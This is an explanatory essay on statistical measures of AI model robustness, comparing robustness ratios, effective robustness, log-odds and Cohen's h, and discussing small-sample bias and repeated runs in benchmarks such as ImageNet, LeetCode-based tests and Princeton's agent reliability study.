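In one study, nine openly available language models answered 100 questions from each of six datasets. The datasets ranged from IMDB, where a model decides whether a film review is positive, to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question under 24 conditions, which combined two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of random noise in the prompt and two settings for randomness in the output. A model counted as robust on a question if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

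Unlike a robustness ratio, this measure doesn't divide by a score on an original version, and it counts a model that repeats the same wrong answer as robust. It still tests whether robustness and accuracy are separate qualities, and they largely were not. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness across all the combinations of model and dataset. The fitted line had a slope of 1.05, so robustness rose slightly faster than accuracy.

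Accuracy and consistency are inevitably linked to some degree, because a model that always answers correctly also always gives the same answer. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues therefore compared their results with a simple baseline in which a model has the same chance of success on every attempt. With 97% accuracy, the chance of being right 24 times in a row is 0.97^24, or 48%. Below 80% accuracy, it is almost zero. On IMDB, the models had accuracies of 95% to 97% and gave consistent answers on 81% to 94% of reviews, far more than the baseline predicts.

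Beating this baseline is easy, however, because real questions differ in difficulty. Suppose that a model always classifies 90% of the film reviews correctly and guesses with even odds on the rest. Its accuracy is 95%, and it answers about 90% of the reviews consistently, while the baseline predicts only 29%. This gap doesn't require any special stability, only that some reviews are easy for the model and others impossible.

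The figure of 92.4% also mixes comparisons between datasets with comparisons between models. Average accuracy ranged from 45% on GPQA to 97% on IMDB, while models often scored within a few points of one another on the same dataset. Much of the correlation may therefore reflect differences in difficulty between datasets. The correlation is good evidence for the paper's main argument, that models are more robust on tasks they perform well on, but weaker evidence that the better of two models on a given task will be the more robust one.

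Some of the paper's results show large differences in robustness that accuracy does not explain. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b had almost the same accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%.

The paper also draws on ToRR, an earlier benchmark of questions about tables. ToRR gives a model a high robustness score if its results on each question vary little between versions of the question. On FinQA, ToRR's set of financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest robustness score of the fourteen models, 0.63, with an accuracy of 4%. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, 47%, and a robustness score of 0.59, while GPT-4o mini had an accuracy of 34% and a robustness score of 0.47. If a model fails every version of a question, its results don't vary, so the weakest models look robust here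 for the same reason as on MSCoRe.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues changed only how the questions were presented, and they warn that their conclusions may not extend to adversarial attacks or to agents that use tools. Other changes can produce the opposite pattern. When *PHRBENCH* inserted false statements into questions, the largest Qwen3 model kept a smaller share of its accuracy than the smallest one. Evaluators therefore cannot assume whether a higher baseline will raise or lower the ratio.

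### Effective robustness

One solution is to measure how performance on the harder tasks normally depends on the baseline, then ask whether a particular model does better or worse than that. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call the difference effective robustness. The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a group of reference models and measure their success rates on the easier and harder subsets.
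2. Convert every success rate to log-odds.
3. Fit a straight line that predicts the harder-subset log-odds from the easier-subset log-odds.
4. For the model of interest, use its baseline and the line to find the expected log-odds on the harder subset, then convert the result back to a success rate.
5. Subtract this expected success rate from the actual one.

In symbols, the line is

log-odds(p_hard) = w × log-odds(p_easy) + b

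where w is the slope and b is the constant. A positive difference in the last step means that the model did better on the harder tasks than reference models with the same baseline would be expected to do.

Suppose the reference models for the tasks given to Models A and B each lose 1 unit of log-odds, so w = 1 and b = −1. Model A's baseline of 90% corresponds to log-odds of 2.2. The line predicts log-odds of 1.2, or a success rate of about 77%.

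| | Baseline | Expected on harder tasks | Expected ratio | Actual on harder tasks | Actual ratio | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 77% | 0.85 | 45% | 0.50 | −32 points |
| Model B | 40% | 20% | 0.49 | 30% | 0.75 | +10 points |

The expected ratio depends on a model's baseline, so a single standard does not work for all models. A ratio of 0.60 would be poor for a model with Model A's baseline but good for one with Model B's.

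Recht and colleagues suggest why models might fall on a line. In their account, each model has a level of skill, each photograph has a level of difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them. If difficulty follows a bell curve in both sets of photographs, the models' results on the two sets will fall on one straight line once accuracies are converted to a scale much like log-odds. They present this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It does match their data in one respect, since the straight line for unconverted ImageNet accuracies predicts about 19% for the weakest model in the table above, which actually scored 24%.

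Taori and colleagues fitted their line to 78 ordinary ImageNet models, and it predicted accuracy on the new photographs from 2019 almost perfectly. They then looked at 86 models whose developers had taken special measures to make them robust. Most of these did no better on the new photographs than the line predicted from their ordinary accuracy. The main exceptions were some models trained on far more data, but their gains were small, with one of the largest being 2.1 percentage points. Apparent improvements in robustness can therefore be ordinary improvements in accuracy, and comparing scores on the harder test alone would not reveal this.

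Taori and colleagues also use the term "relative robustness", but for a difference instead of a ratio. It is the change, in percentage points, in a model's accuracy on the harder set after its developers try to make it more robust.

They introduced this second measure because a model can have high effective robustness and still be a bad choice. On one test with video frames, models trained to resist hostile changes to images scored 6.7 points above the line on average. But among ResNet-50 models, a common design, this training lowered accuracy on the harder frames by an average of 8.5 points. The models were above the line because their baseline accuracy had fallen so far that the line predicted very low accuracy on the harder frames.

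Effective robustness can also disappear as a model improves. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) tracked image models that were pretrained on a large collection of pictures and then fine-tuned on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. During fine-tuning, the models rose above the line, peaked and then fell back towards it, although their accuracy on both the easier and harder tests kept increasing. On the new ImageNet photographs, their effective robustness was gone by the end. The finished model would still give a user more correct answers than the model with the highest effective robustness.

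### What a reference line requires

MSCoRe's automotive results show how the method can change a comparison of language models. ROUGE scores are not success rates, so their log-odds have no clear meaning, but a line through the raw scores will do as an illustration. Phi4-14B's score on hard questions is far below what its easy score would suggest. A least-squares line through the other fourteen models is

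expected hard score = 0.854 × easy score + 2.64

GPT-4o, Bloomz-3B and Llama3.2-3B have ratios of 0.93, 1.06 and 1.45, but all three score between 1.1 and 1.2 points above this line. Most of the apparent advantage of the two small models comes from dividing by a small number.

The result depends on which reference models are used, because with fifteen models one unusual result can matter a great deal. Including Phi4-14B tilts the line, so that GPT-4o is now 4.0 points above it and Llama3.2-3B is just below. It is not clear whether to include Phi4-14B, since its result may reflect a real weakness or a technical fault.

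Image researchers have usually had many more reference models, such as the 78 from 2020 and the more than 100 used in later studies. The models also need to cover a wide range of baselines, because a line fitted only to strong models gives little information about weak ones. Andreassen and colleagues added several simple, low-accuracy models to their reference group for CIFAR-10.

Even across a large group of models, accuracy on a harder subset may not rise in a straight line with ordinary accuracy. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that one model, a ResNet-50, had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models with lower ImageNet accuracy than that ResNet-50 got almost nothing right on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Fitting a single straight line to all these models would make some look robust or fragile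 only because of where they fall relative to the bend. Any harder subset made from an earlier model's failures could have the same problem.

Differences in training data can distort the method's results more seriously. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. On the same harder test, the YFCC models seemed more robust when the baseline was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models mostly seemed more robust when the baseline was photographs from YFCC.

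The reversal happens because models do worse on a baseline test that differs from their training data. A lower baseline score lowers the score that the line predicts for the harder test, so the actual score looks impressive. Robustness ratios have the same weakness, because training on material that resembles the easier subset raises a model's denominator and lowers its ratio.

Shi and colleagues propose using two baseline tests at once, one for each source of training data. The line then becomes a plane:

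log-odds(p_hard) = w₁ × log-odds(p₁) + w₂ × log-odds(p₂) + b

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates on the two baseline tests. They applied this to models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images. With ImageNet as the only baseline, these models had an average effective robustness of 5.96 points across four harder tests. With both baselines, the average was almost exactly zero. The plane also fitted much better. On a test made up of artistic renditions of objects, the share of variation it explained rose from 22% to 98%.

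This correction works only if the evaluator knows what every model trained on. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it does not apply directly to large models with private training data, which include the leading commercial language models. They also left language tests to future work, although Andreassen and colleagues cite earlier research that found a similar linear pattern among question-answering models.

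The 2026 study by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues comes close to providing a reference line for language models, since it predicts robustness from accuracy. However, it uses one line for six datasets and measures consistency instead of success on harder tasks. Measuring effective robustness requires results from many models on the same two subsets. *PHRBENCH* tested eighteen models on the same questions with true and false statements, which is enough for a rough line. That line would show which models lose more accuracy than others with a similar baseline, but not whether differences in their training data explain why.

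## Ratios, differences and odds can rank the same models differently

An evaluator can measure what a model loses on harder tasks by dividing its two success rates, subtracting them, comparing failure rates, or comparing odds. These measures can rank two models' robustness differently when the models have different baselines.

For a new example, suppose Model C solves 45 of 50 easier tasks (90%) and 36 of 50 harder ones (72%), while Model D solves 25 (50%) and 18 (36%).

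| Measure | Model C | Model D | Smaller loss | Harder-subset score at which D would match C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness ratio | 0.80 | 0.72 | C | 40% |
| Percentage-point difference | −18 | −14 | D | 32% |
| Failure ratio | 2.8 | 1.28 | D | none |
| Change in log-odds | −1.25 | −0.58 | D | 22% |
| Cohen's h | −0.47 | −0.28 | D | 27% |

The failure ratio is the failure rate on the harder subset divided by the failure rate on the easier one. C's failures rise from 5 to 14, or 2.8 times as many. Cohen's h, a measure from statistics, is the difference between the two success rates after an arcsine transformation:

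h = 2 arcsin(√p_hard) − 2 arcsin(√p_easy)

C ranks above D only on the robustness ratio. As the last column shows, D's score of 36% on the harder tasks was below the 40% it needed to match C's ratio, but above what it needed on the other scales. D's failure ratio could not have been as bad as C's, because failing all 50 harder tasks would only have doubled D's failures.

Published results can show the same disagreement. *CodeCrash* (2025) tested how well models predict a program's output after researchers add misleading text and other disturbances to the code. GPT-4o's average success rate fell from 68.8% to 56.3% when it answered directly, and from 91.8% to 87.9% when it reasoned step by step first. Reasoning looks more robust by the ratio, the difference and the log-odds. But failures rose by 47% with reasoning and by 40% without it, so answering directly looks more robust by the failure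 ratio. Few users would prefer direct answers, though, since GPT-4o did better on disturbed code with reasoning than on clean code without it.

### What keeps each measure constant

One way to choose a measure is to ask what makes the harder tasks harder. For each of the first four measures in the table, there is a way that tasks could become harder that would give every model the same value of that measure.

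For the robustness ratio, the process is an extra step that all models are equally likely to pass. Suppose each harder task is an easier task plus a login to an unreliable website, which works 80% of the time whichever model tries it. Then

p_hard = 0.8 × p_easy

and every model has a ratio of 0.8. C would score 72% and D would score 40%. Subtraction would show C losing 18 points and D losing 10, although both faced the same obstacle with the same chance of getting past it. The ratio is the right measure here.

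Longer agent tasks often don't work like this, because a model that makes more mistakes in the early steps will probably make more in the later ones too. Suppose a harder task consists of two easier tasks in a row, and the model has the same chance of success on each. Then p_hard = p_easy², and the robustness ratio equals the baseline. It would be 0.90 for Model C and 0.50 for Model D, and the evaluator would learn nothing new about either model from it.

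If log-odds change by the same amount for every model, that is consistent with the harder tasks demanding more of the same skill. In the Rasch model, from educational testing, the log-odds of success equal the test-taker's skill minus the task's difficulty. Raising the difficulty by one unit therefore lowers every test-taker's log-odds by one unit. *To be objective in Experimental Phenomenology* compares raw scores to a distorting mirror, which keeps the parts of a body in the right order but changes their proportions.

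However, the change in log-odds is constant only for individual tasks. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of success on half of the tasks and a 10% chance on the rest, for an average of 50%. Subtracting one unit of log-odds from every task lowers the average to about 40%, a fall of only 0.39 units. A model with a 50% chance on every task would drop to 27%, a fall of one full unit. Two models can therefore face the same increase in difficulty and show different changes in their overall log-odds.

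The percentage-point drop is the same for every model when each loses the same number of tasks. For example, if an alteration made 7 of the 50 tasks impossible and every model had solved those seven, each would lose 14 points. If the alteration instead made seven randomly chosen tasks impossible, each model would lose about 14% of its successes, so the ratio, rather than the difference, would be roughly constant across models.

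The failure ratio is constant when the easier tasks are the harder ones plus some help, such as a hint that prevents a fixed share of failures. On this reading, the help cut C's failures from 14 to 5 and D's from 32 to 25. It prevented a much larger share of C's failures, so removing it lowers C's performance more.

Cohen's h uses an arcsine formula to transform success rates so that their random error is about the same size at every level. This is convenient for statistical tests, but the formula does not correspond to any simple process by which tasks become harder.

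### Counting the living or the dead

Medical researchers have argued about the same choice for decades. In 1958, the physician and biostatistician Mindel Sheps published *Shall We Count the Living or the Dead?* in the New England Journal of Medicine. *Mindel C. Sheps* (Huitfeldt, 2022) explains the argument using two of Sheps's examples, smoking and the polio vaccine.

Suppose 90 of 100 non-smokers survive a certain period, but only 72 would have survived if all 100 had smoked. If smoking never saves a life, it would have killed 18 of the 90 survivors, or 20%. Subtracting the survival ratio, 72/90, from 1 therefore gives the share of a real group that smoking would have killed. Deaths would have risen from 10 to 28, an increase of 180%, but this figure is not a share of any group.

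A polio vaccine, by contrast, can only help people who would otherwise have caught polio, so the natural measure is the share of those cases it prevents. Sheps's rule is to count survivors when measuring a harm and deaths when measuring a benefit.

Making tasks harder resembles a harm, so the rule supports dividing success rates rather than failure rates, as the robustness ratio does. This is a stronger argument than the intuition that a lost answer matters more to a weak model. Dividing success rates also avoids impossible predictions. Applying C's robustness ratio to D predicts a 40% success rate, while applying C's failure ratio predicts a 140% failure rate.

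The argument requires that the harder version never turns a failure into a success. If this holds and the design is paired, C's ratio of 0.80 means that C failed the harder version of 20% of the tasks it had solved. If C also solved the harder version of some tasks it had failed, then it failed the harder version of more than 20% of the tasks it had solved.

Huitfeldt imagines that hidden "switches" in each patient determine whether a treatment affects them. For the survival ratio to be the same across groups, the relevant switch must also be equally common in each group and unrelated to baseline risk. A commenter on the LessWrong post *shall we count the living or the dead* doubts that the switch and baseline risk are unrelated in practice, because whatever puts some patients at extra risk of a side effect probably also makes them more sensitive to a drug that causes it.

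That objection also applies to AI models. A model that barely manages the easier tasks is likely to have more trouble with an added difficulty, so it will lose a larger share of its successes. The ImageNet results fit this pattern, since the weaker models had lower ratios.

Huitfeldt also gives an evolutionary reason why Sheps's rule should suit medicine. Traits that make people ill unless they take a modern drug would have harmed our ancestors, who had no such drugs, so natural selection would have tended to remove them. Traits that matter only when someone takes the drug could persist. Benchmarks have no comparable history, and researchers can easily make a task harder by deleting a hint. The failure ratio may then be the more stable measure.

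Huitfeldt writes that Mark van der Laan and co-workers proposed a measure in 2007 that builds in Sheps's rule, counting either successes or failures depending on the direction of the effect. This measure could replace clamping in robustness scores. For METR's file-search task, where o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%, the result would be a 24% fall in the failure rate.

By contrast, Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) show in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* that each measure captures the effect of some process, but only the difference can separate a treatment's effect from the baseline for both yes-or-no and continuous outcomes. Continuous outcomes matter in AI evaluation because many benchmarks give partial credit.

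Differences are also easier to combine. If a test has equal numbers of coding and biology tasks, and a model loses 10 points on coding and 20 on biology, it loses 15 points overall. Combining the ratios for the two subjects also requires knowing how the model's original successes were divided between them. Differences still favour weak models, however.

### Differences that depend on the scale

The measures in the table have more in common than their formulas suggest, because each amounts to subtraction on a different scale. For the robustness ratio, the scale is the logarithm of the success rate:

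ln R = ln(p_hard) − ln(p_easy)

The disagreement over Models C and D therefore comes from stretching some parts of the 0–100% range more than others. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an example from driving. On a 100 km journey, going 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed was 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it was 60 km/h.

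*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) shows how this can mislead researchers. In a hypothetical memory experiment, people try to recall something after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. Their success rate drops further in one condition, so the researcher concludes that they forget faster in it. But the success rate only indirectly reflects how much information remains in memory. Loftus drew four possible relationships between the two, all compatible with the same results. In two of them, people forget faster in that condition, in another they forget equally fast in both, and in the last they forget more slowly in it.

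Ratios, differences and odds rank two models the same way when one scores higher on the easier tasks and lower on the harder ones. That model has lost more on any scale that preserves the order of scores. In MSCoRe's automotive results, Phi4-14B scored 44.5 on easy questions and 18.0 on hard ones, while GLM4-9B scored 34.2 and 37.7, so Phi4-14B is less robust by all three measures.

Models C and D do not cross over like this, because C is ahead on both subsets. C's fall from 90% to 72% covers a different part of the scale from D's fall from 50% to 36%, and a suitable scale can make either fall look larger. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) extends the warning, arguing that the smallest effect in any two-by-two comparison is always uninterpretable. Here the smallest effect is the 4-point difference between the two models' losses, compared with an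 average gap of 38 points between the models and an average loss of 16 points on the harder tasks.

Models A and B do not cross over either, but B ranks above A on all five measures in the table. Reversing that ranking would require a scale on which falling from 40% to 30% is a bigger loss than falling from 90% to 45%. Such scales exist, but an evaluator would struggle to justify one. Loftus's rule identifies conclusions that hold on every scale, but a conclusion that fails the test may still hold on every scale worth considering.

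Psychologists largely overlooked the problem. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined 66 statistically significant interactions from the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*. In an interaction, one factor appears to change the effect of another. Only four of the 66 would hold under every change of scale. The researchers also showed 100 people, mostly psychology students and academics, an interaction that a change of scale could remove, and only four people noticed the problem.

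### Cohen's h as a robustness measure

Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, proposed replacing the relative drop with Cohen's h. They studied harmless changes such as typing errors, capital letters and paraphrases, which sometimes help a model. For example, Llama 2 wrongly answered yes when asked whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous, but answered correctly when the question was in capitals.

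Ackerman and colleagues calculate the relative drop separately for each question, so it is undefined whenever the model gets the original wrong and any variant right. Leaving those questions out biases the average. The relative drop also treats gains and losses unequally. A fall from 80% to 10% is a drop of 87.5%, but a rise from 10% to 80% is a drop of −700%. Cohen's h is defined for every pair of scores and gives these two changes the same size with opposite signs. Ackerman and colleagues divide it by π so that it runs from −1 to 1, which makes the fall −0.5 and the rise 0.5.

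One study tested seven models on three sets of questions. On average, accuracy fell slightly, and only one of the 21 average values of h was more than negligible by the usual rule of thumb. Averaging the absolute values of h instead raised most results from negligible to small, because changes in opposite directions no longer cancelled out. This average can therefore show changes that a ratio of two overall success rates can hide.

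But Cohen's h does not remove the influence of the baseline. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the average size of the change rose almost in step with accuracy. It was 0.06 for Flan-T5-XXL, which got 13% right, and 0.16 for Mixtral, which got 39% right. As on ToRR, a model that is nearly always wrong has few answers that can change.

This affects how Ackerman and colleagues compare models. They describe Flan-T5-XXL as the most robust and the newer, more accurate Llama 3 as only moderately robust. Llama 3's apparent disadvantage came entirely from PopQA, where it answered 37% of the questions correctly. On the other two question sets, the average size of the change was 0.07 for both models.

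Few papers seem to have adopted the proposal. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026), a study of models that write code, still uses the relative drop. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports drops and ranges of scores, and *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) subtracts a model's worst accuracy from its best. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) uses an effect size, but one that measures how far the model's outputs shift, whether or not they become less accurate.

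*CodeCrash* reports both relative and absolute drops, so readers can check whether a conclusion depends on which one is used. It prefers the relative drop because clean scores differ so much with and without step-by-step reasoning. The two measures are also most likely to disagree when clean scores are far apart.

### Scores close to 100%

When models solve almost all the easier tasks, the ratio adds little to the harder-subset score. Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026), in *PerfArena*, gave 13 models 99 problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. There were 33 problems at each of three difficulty levels, and each model attempted every problem once in each of seven programming languages, making 231 attempts per level. These are the results for six of the models:

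| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Ratio of hard to easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 99% | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 0.97 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 100% | 99% | 92% | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99% | 94% | 87% | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 99% | 94% | 73% | 0.74 |

All 13 models passed at least 98% of the easy attempts, so dividing by the easy score hardly changes anything. GPT-5.6 Sol has a higher ratio than GPT-6 Astra only because it failed a few easy attempts.

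Measures based on failures become unstable at this end of the scale. Astra's pass rates imply that it failed only twice, both times on hard problems. With no easy failures, its failure ratio would require dividing by zero, and its log-odds on the easy problems are infinite. GPT-5.4 mini failed 3 easy attempts and 62 hard ones, a failure ratio of about 21. One more easy failure would have reduced this ratio to 15.5 but left the robustness ratio at 0.74.

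Even that ratio depends heavily on a few problems. GPT-5.4 mini failed five hard problems in all seven languages, which accounts for 35 of its 62 failures on hard problems. It passed 86% of its attempts on the other 28 hard problems, and its ratio would be 0.87 if the five were excluded.

High ratios on this test also reflect how easy LeetCode's hard problems have become for current models. Rua and colleagues gave the same models ten heavier programs to write, including a simulation of orbiting bodies, again in seven languages. GPT-6 Astra, which had passed 99% on the hard LeetCode problems, passed every attempt, while GLM-5.3-flash fell from 92% to 31%. Some of that fall may come from the different format, since these tasks require whole programs instead of single functions. But it would have been hard to predict such a large gap between the two models from their LeetCode scores.

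## What a small number of tasks does to the ratio

Model B's robustness ratio of 0.75 comes from six successes on the harder tasks and eight on the easier ones. One fewer success on the easier tasks would raise the ratio to 6/7, or 0.86, and one fewer on the harder tasks would lower it to 5/8, or 0.63. Either change could easily happen by chance, so a rerun might make the same model look clearly more or less robust.

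Model A's ratio is steadier. The same two changes would move it from 0.50 to 0.53 or 0.44. One more success on a harder task raises A's ratio by 1/18 and B's by 1/8, because the ratio divides by the number of easier tasks the model solved. B would need about 45 easier tasks to reach the 18 successes that A gets from 20.

Subsets this small are common. Tasks written by experts are expensive, and evaluators then divide them by subject or difficulty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, mention FrontierMath, which has around 300 mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, the basis of the usual error bars, which are unreliable for small samples.)

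### Why the ratio is too high on average

Random errors in the denominator push the average ratio above its true value. Suppose Model B solves six harder tasks and is expected to solve eight easier ones, which gives a ratio of 0.75. If it solves four extra easier tasks by luck, the ratio falls to 6/12, or 0.50. If it solves four fewer, the ratio rises to 6/4, or 1.50. The rise is three times as large as the fall, so the errors do not cancel out over many repetitions.

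The size of this bias follows from a short calculation. Let p be the true success rate on the easier subset, n the number of easier tasks, and d the error in the observed rate. If the two subsets are independent, the average ratio is p_hard times the average of 1/(p + d). For small errors,

1/(p + d) ≈ 1/p − d/p² + d²/p³

The average of d is zero, and the average of d² is p(1 − p)/n, the variance of a success rate. Substituting these gives

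average ratio ≈ R + R(1 − p)/(np)

With 20 easier tasks, the bias is about 7.5% of the ratio for Model B and 0.6% for Model A. B's ratio would average about 0.81 by this formula. An exact calculation gives 0.82, because the formula leaves out smaller terms.

For a single evaluation, this bias matters less than chance, which typically moves B's ratio by about 0.3 in either direction. The bias is also easy to reduce by adding one to both the number of easier tasks solved and the total number of easier tasks. This changes B's baseline from 8/20 to 9/21 and its ratio from 0.75 to 0.70. The correction removes nearly all the bias unless the model is likely to solve none of the easier tasks, but the random variation remains.

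The bias is usually smaller in a paired design, because a lucky choice of tasks raises both success rates. It disappears if a model never solves the altered version of a task it failed in its original form. Model B then has a 75% chance of solving the altered version of each task it originally solved, so the expected ratio is 0.75 however many tasks it solved.

### Averaging ratios across subjects

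Evaluators often calculate a ratio for each subject and then average the ratios. Suppose a model solves 16 of 20 easier coding tasks and 12 of 20 harder ones, a ratio of 0.75. In biology, it solves 2 of 20 easier tasks and 3 of 20 harder ones, a ratio of 1.50. The average of the two ratios is 1.13, even though the model solved 18 easier tasks in total and only 15 harder ones, a ratio of 0.83.

The average of the ratios gives each subject the same weight, so one additional biology success outweighs four lost coding successes. The ratio of the totals weights each subject by its number of easier successes, so coding gets 16/18 of the weight. Equal weights make sense if the subjects are equally important and the model solved plenty of easier tasks in each. Here biology has only two easier successes, so equal weights mostly add noise.

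Averaging more ratios reduces the noise but not the upward bias. If an evaluator gave Model B fifty independent tests like the original one, the average of the fifty ratios would be close to 0.82, while the ratio of the total scores would be close to the true 0.75.

### Zero denominators and ratios above 1

A model that solves none of the easier tasks has no robustness ratio, because the denominator is zero. This would almost never happen to Model B, but a model with a 5% success rate has a 36% chance of failing all 20 easier tasks.

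Discarding every test in which the model solves none of the easier tasks biases the average ratio downward, because the remaining tests are those where the model was lucky on the easier tasks. Suppose the model with a 5% success rate does equally well on harder tasks, so its true ratio is 1. The ratios from the remaining tests would average only about 0.77.

Some analysts add half a success to each subset's count to avoid dividing by zero. If the subsets are the same size, a model that fails every task then gets a ratio of 0.5/0.5, or 1, and appears perfectly robust. It is better to decide before the test how many successes on the easier subset a ratio requires, and to publish the two counts without a ratio if a model has fewer.

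Ratios above 1 are much more common. Model B would solve more of the harder tasks than of the easier ones in about one test in five, even though its true success rate is lower on the harder tasks. The alteration can also help a model, as the renamed files did for o1 in METR's search task. Clamping sets the ratio to exactly 1 in both cases, whereas new runs can help distinguish luck from a real improvement.

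### Why weak models crowd both ends of a ranking

Suppose 20 models all have a true ratio of 0.75. Ten have a baseline success rate of 90% and ten have one of 20%, and each attempts 20 easier and 20 harder tasks. The measured ratios of the models with the 90% baseline will typically be within about 0.13 of the true value, but those of the models with the 20% baseline will vary by 0.5 or more.

A weak model succeeds, on average, on four easier tasks and three harder ones. Its ratio would be 2.0 if it succeeded on two easier tasks and four harder ones, and 0.17 if it succeeded on six easier tasks and one harder one. Neither result would be surprising among ten such models. The ranking will therefore tend to have weak models at the top and bottom and strong ones in the middle, even though all 20 are equally robust.

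An evaluator who sees this pattern should check the counts before explaining why some weak models seem robust and others fragile. Plotting each model's ratio against its number of successes on the easier tasks shows the problem, because the ratios vary less as that number increases.

### More runs or more tasks

Running every task several times is a cheap way to collect more results, but it removes only some of the uncertainty. A model's score depends on luck in its runs and also on which tasks the evaluator happened to choose. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separate the two. For N tasks with K runs each,

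variance of the score = (σ_b² + μ_w/K)/N

where σ_b² measures how much the model's chance of success differs between tasks, and μ_w measures how much its results vary between runs on the same task. More runs shrink only the second part. More tasks shrink both.

In one experiment, 16 models each attempted 99 recent LeetCode problems, with five runs per problem for each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so the repeated runs added little information. Unlimited runs of the same problems would narrow a confidence interval by at most 14% for the median model and at most 23% for the model whose runs varied most.

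For the median model, the average variance between runs of the same task (μ_w) was about a third of the variance between tasks (σ_b²). At that ratio, five runs on each of 20 tasks are about as informative as one run on each of 25 tasks, and even unlimited runs on the 20 tasks are only as informative as one run on each of about 27. An evaluator who treats the 100 runs as 100 separate tasks will be far too confident. Zhou and colleagues found that pooling runs this way made intervals about half as wide as they should be for conclusions about new problems.

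New tasks usually cost more than new runs, so some repetition can still be worthwhile. If a task costs c_task to produce and each run costs c_run, the most efficient number of runs is

K* = √(μ_w c_task / (σ_b² c_run))

On one benchmark with a fairly low setting for randomness, repeating runs becomes worthwhile once a task costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run. Repetition would help more at higher randomness settings, or on tasks that models solve about half the time. At least two runs are also needed to measure how much a model's results vary between runs.

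Repeating runs also helps more when the evaluator compares the original and altered forms of the same tasks. A task that is difficult in one form is usually difficult in the other, so much of the variation between tasks cancels out and the remaining uncertainty comes mainly from variation between runs.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured a similar effect when comparing pairs of models on the same questions. In one example, two models each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. If each model is run once and the results are not paired by question, their scores must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing the results or averaging over many runs reduces this to about 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

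The same reasoning should apply to one model on original and altered tasks, unless the alteration ruins the model's performance on some tasks and doesn't affect it on others. In that case, the average loss depends on which tasks the evaluator chose, and only adding more tasks can reduce the resulting uncertainty.

### The Princeton study of agent reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues, combines small task sets with repeated, paired runs. Its final version, published in 2026, tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks left after faulty ones were removed.

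The study uses twelve metrics for four aspects of reliability: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Robustness is the average of three clamped ratios, one each for tool faults, format changes and paraphrases. According to Princeton's *Methodology* page, a score of 1 means that the disturbance "caused no degradation", but an agent can also reach 1 through luck.

Each agent attempted every original task five times. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, to zero where possible. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version with 14 models, reports 500 benchmark runs in total, each covering a whole task set, or about 18 per model on each benchmark. If the original tasks took five of these and the five paraphrases another five, about eight remained for faults and format changes together.

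#### Reasons for dividing by the baseline

The researchers wanted to measure reliability separately from capability. In their view, accuracy measures how often an agent fails, while reliability describes how it fails. Two agents may have the same accuracy, but one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails on different tasks each time. The first is easier to debug and to use safely. The researchers designed the metrics so that "accuracy gains don't automatically lead to reliability gains", and chose them before running the experiments so that their expectations would not influence the choice.

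They also respond to the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They argue that this is true of a model that never fails, but that current models are far from that point on realistic agent tasks. They recommend reporting reliability alongside accuracy.

These are good reasons to measure robustness, but dividing by the baseline only partly separates robustness from baseline performance. In the ImageNet results, the ratio rose with accuracy even though the loss in log-odds hardly changed. The baseline also affects how noisy the ratio is, so two equally robust agents can have very different chances of an extreme score.

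#### Ceiling effects

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists each agent's accuracy beside its three ratios and their average. These are six of the 15 agents:

| Accuracy | Faults | Format changes | Paraphrases | Average robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 62.2% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 50.3% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 44.2% | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
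| 27.9% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 16.7% | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

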